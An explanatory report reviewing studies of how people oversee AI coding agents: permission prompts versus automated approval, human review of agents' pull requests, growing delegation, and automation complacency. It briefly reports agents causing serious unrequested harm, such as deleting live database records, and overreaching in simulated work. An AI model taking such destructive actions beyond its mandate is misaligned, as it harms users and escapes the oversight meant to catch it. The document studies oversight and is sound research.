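A programmer who approves a destructive command at work could lose a week of code or a customer's data, while a tester who does so in someone else's test environment loses nothing. That risk ought to make programmers more careful, though the surveys suggest that many still approve actions without close review. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for people working on something they care about, but nobody knows by how much. To match auto mode, they would have to be more than six times as good at noticing danger, which seems unlikely for the average user but quite possible for a careful one.

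Anthropic also analysed real sessions, where users did have something to lose. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

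These percentages don't show how often either arrangement leads to harm, because they leave out all the sessions that Anthropic's systems didn't flag. The comparison between them is also uncertain. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have worked on different tasks. If a blocked action was enough to get a session flagged, auto mode's total would also have included more harmless sessions, which alone would have lowered its percentage.

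Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in long sessions without interruptions, produced or paid for most of this evidence. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic hired two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, to test how auto mode handles attacks, and it strengthened the product after Apollo's tests. The firms' work provides some reassurance about auto mode but little evidence about how well people review prompts.

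The experiment also compared auto mode only with the existing kind of prompt. A company could ask less often and explain more, for example by saying that a command will permanently delete 400 files. Anthropic has said that running commands in a sandbox cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The experiment's early results suggest that asking less often wouldn't be enough, since most testers missed the command even before they had seen many prompts. Explaining more might work better. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, though they may just be more careful people.

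Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that tested another alternative. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences they would accept. The rules stopped less overreach than either of the other methods. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received prompts, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far. Giving people more control over the policy therefore doesn't help much if they end up answering the same prompts.

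Both companies answer that critics should compare automated review with what people actually do when prompted. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users turn the protections off, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's figures on allow rules and bypass mode support this argument, and the experiment was designed to measure how people ordinarily respond to prompts, not how they would respond if they were fully attentive.

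That is a good argument for offering auto mode and a reasonable one for making it the default for the average user. But it doesn't show that people can't review actions, since nobody has tested them with prompts designed to be read. It also doesn't address how changing the default affects the careful minority of users.

OpenAI says that its automated reviewer, Auto-review, "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and Anthropic gives a similar warning about auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to live systems could do serious damage.

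Some of Anthropic's customers do this. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but checks each of Claude's actions by hand when it works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their examples don't show how common the practice is. Both men kept action review for a small part of their work, where prompts are few enough to read and a mistake would be hard to undo.

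## Do people still check the finished work?

Programmers who let an agent run commands unsupervised can still read its code before they merge it. If they do, the norm of human review survives for the code, even though no one reviews the agent's individual actions. This is easiest to check in software, because a pull request records who commented on it, approved it and merged it, and when. From mid-2025 to early 2026, a growing share of agents' pull requests showed some sign of human review. These records are much weaker evidence of how carefully people read the code than of whether they reviewed it at all.

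### Pull requests with no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Only AI tools had reviewed another 22.7%, and the remaining 15.9% showed some sign of human involvement.

People were about as likely to review an agent's code as a human programmer's, even though those figures suggest that they had largely stopped checking agents' work. The comparison covers the projects in which the dataset has pull requests by both. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's, while 71.1% of the agents' and 65.5% of the people's had a review of some kind.

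By subtraction, about 74% of the agents' pull requests in the remaining projects had no recorded review, and these projects are the main reason the overall review rate is low. Many of them may have only one active developer, who has no colleague to ask for a review.

Agents' and people's pull requests differed more in how they were reviewed than in how often. Of the reviewed pull requests in the shared projects, people reviewed 8.1% of the agents' without any AI tool taking part, compared with 25.2% of the people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on people's work. Someone who writes such an instruction may have read the code closely or only seen that a test failed.

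### What the records miss

Duma and colleagues classified every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they had no way to tell whether anyone had read it. Their unreviewed group may therefore include pull requests that someone read and approved without commenting.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand, excluding those reviewed only by bots. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer had either given feedback that the agent acted on or made changes personally. In 79.1% there was no visible back-and-forth, though people can also check the code before the pull request exists.

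Reviewers had stepped in on 29 of the 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but on only 1 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues suspect that the projects' own habits explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is where users give feedback. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request when it starts and takes feedback there, whereas a Codex user can ask for corrections inside Codex and open the pull request once satisfied. Better code from Codex or more careless users are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

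Rejections can also go unexplained. A third of the 353 rejected pull requests in the same study had no recorded reason. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 281 pull requests on which only AI tools had commented, and 98 of them were closed without being merged. The AI tools had made no formal decisions, so a person probably rejected many of the 98 without explaining why, although some projects close inactive requests automatically.

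The records can also overstate checking. Duma and colleagues counted comments such as "thanks" and "LGTM", programmers' shorthand for "looks good to me", as human review.

### Coverage rose after mid-2025

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2.5 million pull requests, up to February 2026, from 2,860 public projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, over 50% of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests.

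This drop seems to extend beyond a few very busy projects. Among projects with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. That gave people more time to read the changes, though pull requests may have spent some of it in a queue.

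Projects were selective about which agent changes they reviewed. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For people's code, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide what to review by perceived risk. A team that relies on tests to catch an agent's mistakes has good reason to review the tests the agent wrote, even though they look harmless because customers never run them.

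The answer depends largely on what counts as a review. The table shows who took part, averaged across projects. The figure in the "nobody" row is higher than the 12% above because it covers the whole period and gives small projects as much weight as large ones.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
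| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

People's pull requests had an independent review 48% of the time. For agents' pull requests, the figure was 65.5% if the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer of its code, and 25.4% if that person counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

GitHub's refusal to count the requester's approval is stricter than the human-review norm, which requires only that a person check the AI's output. Under that norm, the requester's own review is enough. According to these figures, people kept to this norm more than to the older custom of having a colleague look at every change. The requester knows what the code was meant to do, but a colleague is more likely to notice that the request itself was a bad idea.

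### Individual reviewers approved more and commented less

Coverage counts a pull request as reviewed whether someone glanced at it for two seconds or read it for an hour. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring effort by following the same people over time. It compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half, for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025.

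From the first tenth of reviewers' reviews to the last, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because people who had learned to trust agents for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code from the agents would also have produced more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have little to comment on.

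The study's comparisons rule out some simpler explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests. Those pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, because approvals of people's pull requests fell in the same projects. The rise also tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, whereas a better model should have affected everyone at about the same time. Even so, reviewers who also assigned the tasks may have learned to choose ones that agents do well. The study did not measure code quality, so it can't show whether reviewers' trust was earned or they were careless.

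A second analysis of the same reviewers makes reflexive approval look a little less likely. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 10,104 of the reviewers' comments for variety of vocabulary, technical detail and concrete suggestions, among other things. They found no steady decline in any of these, and the average comment stayed about 17 or 18 words long. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were as specific as before. This would be consistent with reviewers saving their effort for code that seemed to need it. It doesn't show that they chose the right code, since a bug in a change that looked fine would have gone through without a comment.

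### How coverage can rise while attention falls

The Agarwal and Yu studies measure different things, in periods that barely overlap, and the trends they found could both occur in a single team. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless present the two trends as opposites, with oversight growing in one study and weakening in the other.

A hypothetical team merges 100 agent pull requests a month, 10 of which contain a serious bug. Its two reviewers have 500 minutes each to check them. In June they review half of the pull requests, spending 20 minutes on each, and catch four out of every five bugs in the code they read. By February the team expects them to review nearly every pull request in the same total time, so they spend 11 minutes on each and catch only one bug in three.

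| | June | February |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged or reviewed for merging | 100 | 100 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 50 | 90 |
| Minutes per review | 20 | 11 |
| Serious bugs in the reviewed code | 5 | 9 |
| Bugs the reviewers catch | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs that get through | 6 | 7 |

Coverage has risen from 50% to 90%, but each reviewer has become less thorough, and one more bug gets through. The share of bugs a team catches is its coverage multiplied by the share that reviewers catch in the code they read. In June, that was 50% of 80%, or 40%. At 90% coverage, reviewers have to catch at least about 44% of the bugs in the code they read to match June's result. If they caught 60%, the team would catch a larger share of bugs than in June, even with less thorough reviewers.

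The catch rates are invented, and none of the studies of pull-request records measured real ones. Programmers often describe the mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and found that the most commonly described reaction to a heavier load was to review less deeply. These are opinions, many from people with something to sell, but records from large projects are consistent with them.

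In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with late 2025 to mid-2026. In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

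By mid-2026, however, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code written with AI help, and to 46% for code in which the researchers detected no AI. Regular contributors' typical output had nearly tripled, so much of the drop could come from spreading a similar number of comments over far more code.

Comments per line are only a rough guide to attention. AI-written code may be wordier, and AI reviewers may now make the routine comments that people used to make. Comments per line also fell sharply for code with no detected AI use, though some of that code probably had undetected AI help. Still, the combination of steady coverage and far fewer comments per line matches what the invented team's reviewers would produce.

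Review coverage did fall where automation was heaviest. The study found 42 accounts that used automated tools to get 300 or more pull requests merged in at least one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests by the end of the study period, down from about half in early 2024. Some programmers have stopped trying to read everything. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

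### When output outgrows the reviewers

The most detailed record of this pressure comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

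The company nearly doubled output per developer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't show that reviewed and unreviewed pull requests both increased in number. Suppose the company began with 100 pull requests a month, of which people reviewed 89. After the growth it would have 310. People would review about 211 of them, more than twice as many as before, and about 99 would go unreviewed, up from 11.

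The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers kept up the work that takes the most thought but could not do more of it, so they approved much of the extra code without comment.

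The fall in human review looks more like a shortage of time than habituation. Part of it was also company policy, because towards the end of the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers did not give AI-written code a lighter review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a merge.

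The company set a target for merged pull requests and paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than those at most firms. In the public projects that Agarwal's team studied, review coverage of agents' work rose during much of the same period. Human review does not seem to change in the same direction everywhere when agents write more of the code.

### Merges, reverts and later fixes

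He and colleagues found no sign that the company had to undo or repair more of its code, as it should have if lighter review had let many more bugs through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is the most reassuring evidence about quality, though it covers one company and a short period. A security hole may go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage.

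The result has two possible explanations. AI reviewers may have caught the bugs that people no longer looked for. Or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many bugs, in which case losing them did little harm to quality. Either way, the company lost another benefit of review, which is that programmers learn what their colleagues' code does.

Merge rates are harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests when only AI tools had commented on them and 68.4% when only people had. They see this as evidence that AI reviewers can't replace human ones, and most of the AI comments on the abandoned pull requests were unhelpful. But people may choose to review changes they already expect to merge, which could also explain the gap. The lower figure does show that projects did not automatically merge pull requests after an AI review.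 Copilot could not yet approve pull requests when these projects made their decisions, so later records may look different.

Studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. Agarwal and colleagues list some that found lower rates and one that found higher rates for Claude and Codex. Even if the studies agreed, acceptance rates would not show how well people check the work, because a high rate could come from good code or from lazy reviewers.

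Experiments can test this more directly, because the researchers know which changes are wrong. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. That is a bad sign for result review, because agents make large changes easy to produce. At the company with the doubling target, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

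### What reviewers say they do

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with code written by people. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if some doubt remained after review, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

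The records only partly support this. Half of the agents' pull requests in Agarwal's sample received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

Both patterns make sense if reviewers are selective about which changes they check closely. In the same survey, people said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with evidence beyond the automatic checks, and had a person who would answer for it. They may approve a small change from a colleague's agent with little scrutiny but examine a large one from a stranger carefully. Answers about what people would do when in doubt also don't show how often they read closely enough to have doubts.

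The 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were less confident that close reading can continue. Although 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 21% relied on another developer to review the code, which fits the finding that the person who invoked the agent is often the only human reviewer.

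The survey's answers about permission prompts showed that developers did not check agents' actions as carefully as they read the code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did. Most of the others might never discover a command that leaked a password but left the code unchanged.

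### Documents, analysis and messages

Office work leaves no comparable record of whether anyone checked it. A forwarded report leaves the same sent email whether the sender read it closely or not at all. An approval in Copilot Cowork adds only a record that the user agreed to send the email.

Wu and colleagues cite one finding from outside programming, that knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This is a reason for concern, but the finding is based on self-reports and doesn't show how often people sent work they hadn't read.

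The pull-request figures are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. An analyst who forwards an agent's sales forecast to a client has no automated tests or reviewer to wait for, much like a lone programmer who merges an agent's code without asking anyone else.

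## Do users hand over more as they gain experience?

Anthropic found in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy that experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve the agent's actions and interrupt it more often than newcomers do. They may have learned to trust the agent and changed how they supervise it, but the study doesn't show whether individual users changed. In Claude's chat window, however, the longest-standing users were less likely than newer ones to hand over a task with little discussion.

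### Auto-approval and interruptions

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does from a user's message until it stops.

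A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If users were equally likely to interrupt at any turn, newcomers would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions and experienced users in about 31%.

Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

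The two trends are also connected. A newcomer who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. A user with auto-approve on has to interrupt to stop a bad action. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often and still stop fewer mistakes in total, and the interruption rate alone doesn't show whether they did.

### Why experienced users might behave differently

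Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It also thinks users are changing how they supervise Claude, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Both could be true of the same user, but auto-approval could also have risen without anyone trusting Claude more.

Heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, a rate few newcomers would ever reach.

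A change in the mix of users could produce Anthropic's result even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose, using invented figures, that cautious users always auto-approve 10% of their sessions and confident users always auto-approve 50%. If a quarter of newcomers are confident, newcomers average 20%. If cautious people use the product less, so that confident users make up four-fifths of those who reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 42%.

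Claude Code's old default of manual approval could have had a similar effect, since someone who wanted auto-approve from the start may have taken a few weeks to set it up. Anthropic acknowledges this could explain part of the shift.

Users' knowledge of the subject also matters, apart from their experience with the tool. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Claude rated expertise separately for each task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Much of the gap came from differences in the work. After Anthropic accounted for the kind of task, its value and several other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions, or roughly 40% in all. Experts may hand over more per prompt because they can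 describe what they want.

Better data could separate the main explanations:

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users come to trust the agent | The same people from their first session onwards, on similar tasks | They auto-approve more after successes and less after failures |
| Users switch from approving to monitoring | Refusals and interruptions together, in sessions with known mistakes | Experienced users catch as many mistakes as they did when approving each action |
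| Heavy users were different from the start | The early sessions of people who later reached 750 | They already auto-approved often |
| Users adjust a cautious default | New users who start, at random, with different settings | Newcomers who start with auto-approve keep it, and the gap with experienced users shrinks |

Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could probably make the comparisons over time from its own records. Its August 2026 change of default is a rough version of the last test, though models and users also changed over the same months.

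### Longer turns and bigger tasks

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Most turns were small jobs, and the growth in unsupervised work came from a small minority of turns.

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain why the longest turns grew, because they grew steadily instead of jumping with each release. It concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about six weeks. Anthropic suspects the newcomers were partly the cause. If so, changes in who uses the product could also have affected the earlier rise.

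From August to December 2025, Anthropic employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have trusted Claude more, or they may have had less to correct. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, supports the second explanation. The simulated users, which do not build up trust, corrected more capable agents less.

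OpenAI's data show a steep rise in the size of the tasks people delegate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

This measure can rise without people becoming more willing to delegate. Anyone who sends more requests in a month has more chances to send a big one. Newcomers with ambitious projects could also have raised the share, because the study measured whoever was using Codex each month, and the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June.

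Data on Codex use inside OpenAI comes closer to tracking the same people over time. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The rise looks too fast to come from trust built up over hundreds of sessions. During this period OpenAI was also running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex, which may have mattered more.

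Most outside customers used Codex much less heavily than OpenAI's staff did. About 64% of individual users never had two agents working at once during a week in June, compared with 11% of staff.

### Less human involvement in complex work

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

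The difference doesn't show that anyone's behaviour changed over time. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may be more likely to set complex tasks. Still, it means people were least involved in the work that was hardest for an agent to get right.

Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But an agent won't ask for clarification if it hasn't detected that it misunderstood the task.

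### Chat users became more collaborative

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures delegation by the share of conversations that are "directive", meaning that the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that this share rose on Claude's website from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Collaborative conversations, in which people refine work with Claude or learn from it, were again the majority in November, at 52%. Their share was 53% in February 2026, according to the news site PPC Land.

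The March edition compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to refine work over several rounds and "much less likely" to use Claude directively (Anthropic, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users might automate more.

This seems to contradict the Claude Code figures, but the measures differ. A one-line request to translate a letter counts as directive, even though it leaves Claude few decisions. Someone who spends an hour refining a business plan with Claude may be giving it far more of the work.

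People also choose different products for different kinds of work. As programmers moved their coding from the website to Claude Code, the tasks they were most willing to delegate disappeared from the website's figures. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) reported that producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat, but a single prompt in the median Claude Code session. Claude Code users left more decisions to Claude even when both products ran the same model. An experienced user could therefore collaborate with Claude in one product and delegate to it in the other.

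Both comparisons leave out people who gave up. The March edition notes that its data doesn't include people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. Someone who lost a day's work to an unsupervised agent might also quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experienced users as a group look more trusting.

Research on ChatGPT also found more consultation than delegation. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues in which "asking" made up nearly half of all prompts, a larger share than "doing". Codex users mostly asked it to carry out work, but fewer than 1% of the individuals who used either product in the four weeks to mid-June had used Codex. That figure understates how many people delegate, because ChatGPT can do some agentic work. Still, frequent chatbot use had not led most users to a separate agent.

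### Early adopters of Perplexity's browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in stages, so early and late users can be compared. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Perplexity employees, found that people who got access on 9 July 2025 were twice as likely to use the browser's agent as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October. The earlier users also made nine times as many requests to the agent.

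Experience probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two groups. The first group consisted of people who paid 200 dollars a month for Perplexity's top plan and users selected from a waiting list, so they were probably keener to begin with. They also had about 15 weeks to make requests before the data ended on 22 October, while the later group had about three. If the counts cover the whole period, as they appear to, the first group made less than twice as many requests per week as the later group.

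Perplexity's later agent, Computer, worked for much longer without its users stopping it. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Perplexity's search product, using cases where the same person typed nearly identical requests into both. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session, and search for 33 seconds. In an online summary of the study, Yang adds that users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of search sessions. Per minute of work, they stopped Computer about one-fortieth as often as search.

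Yang takes the low stop rate to mean that users largely trust Computer to finish. They may also have gone to do something else. Users had other chances to object, since Computer asked for approval in 24% of sessions and asked open questions in 17%. The stop rate is far below the rough estimate of 19% to 31% for Claude Code, perhaps because programmers are more likely to watch an agent work, or because Perplexity and Anthropic count interruptions differently.

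### Handing over work but not decisions

Programmers can let an agent write nearly all of the code and still decide what it builds. In most of the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, yet users were often particular about what they wanted and how the agent should do it. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

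Users also shift some of their supervision to before the agent starts. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 19 experienced developers worked with their usual coding agents and then drew diagrams of how they supervised them. The researchers combined these into a sequence of seven stages, from planning and monitoring to reviewing the result and updating the agent's standing instructions. When they applied the sequence to Reddit discussions, they found developers concentrating their effort on planning, passing some supervision to other agents, and turning advice they often repeated into reusable instructions. A user who has done this may have little reason to interrupt the agent, and usage data would then show few interruptions, as they would for someone who had stopped paying attention.

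The volume of work can also force people to supervise differently. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so employees built tools to monitor the agents. This fits Anthropic's account of a change from approving to monitoring, but these employees had too much output to read, whether or not they trusted it.

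### Following the same engineers

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. Most said they spent less time on development tasks when they used AI, and 82% said this about writing code. Over the six months, their work shifted modestly from creating code towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

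The engineers reported their own impressions, and the second survey came before GitHub, OpenAI and Cursor had released their cloud agents. Both surveys also excluded anyone who wasn't using an AI assistant at the time. So the study suggests that people who kept using assistants gradually moved towards supervision, but it can't show whether they later approved fewer actions by agents.

A 2025 study by Sarkar, cited by Anthropic, used data from Cursor and found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. They may write clearer instructions or recognise good code faster. Because the finding concerns experience in software development, it doesn't show that anyone accepted more code as they got used to the agent.

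### Delegating without more trust

In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey of developers, which Vella and Blincoe discuss, about 60% viewed AI tools favourably, down from more than 70% in earlier years, and more of them distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it. This counts against the idea that people delegate mainly because their trust has grown. However, the survey questions different people each year, so sentiment could have fallen because sceptics had started using the tools, even if existing users had grown more confident.

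Anthropic linked a 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. The survey covered users' views of AI's abilities, not their trust in it. People who automated more of their sessions thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this by delegating, or delegated because they already believed it. Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't show which came first.

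Developers can also delegate more to an agent they don't fully trust if checking its work takes less time than doing the job themselves. A programmer with a good set of tests might let an agent try a repair even when they think it has only a half chance of working, because a failed attempt wastes only a few minutes.

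## What happens to attention when people supervise reliable machines?

Usage records can show that someone approved an agent's work or interrupted it, but seldom whether they were paying attention. Researchers who study pilots and drivers can observe attention more directly by filming people's hands and eyes or making the automation fail on purpose. Much of their work suggests that people check a machine less carefully once it has worked steadily for a while, though some drivers stop paying full attention almost at once.

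### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used industrial plants and cockpits to explain why people are poor supervisors of automation. She argued that engineers who think the human operator is unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

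Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because they gain that knowledge by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. They usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than normal.

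The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond to an emergency within a minute can't do that.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

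Even an alert operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions properly. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person. It also makes them too fast for anyone to follow each one, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess them.

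The less often an automated system fails, the less practice its operators get at handling failures, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Programmers who learned to code before AI assistants may be in a similar position.

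Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and it fits some uses of AI better than others. She was mainly concerned with emergencies, and she observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time. Her plant operator is much more like someone watching an agent click through a website at full speed than like a programmer reviewing a pull request, who can take an hour and run the tests.

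### Complacency in the laboratory

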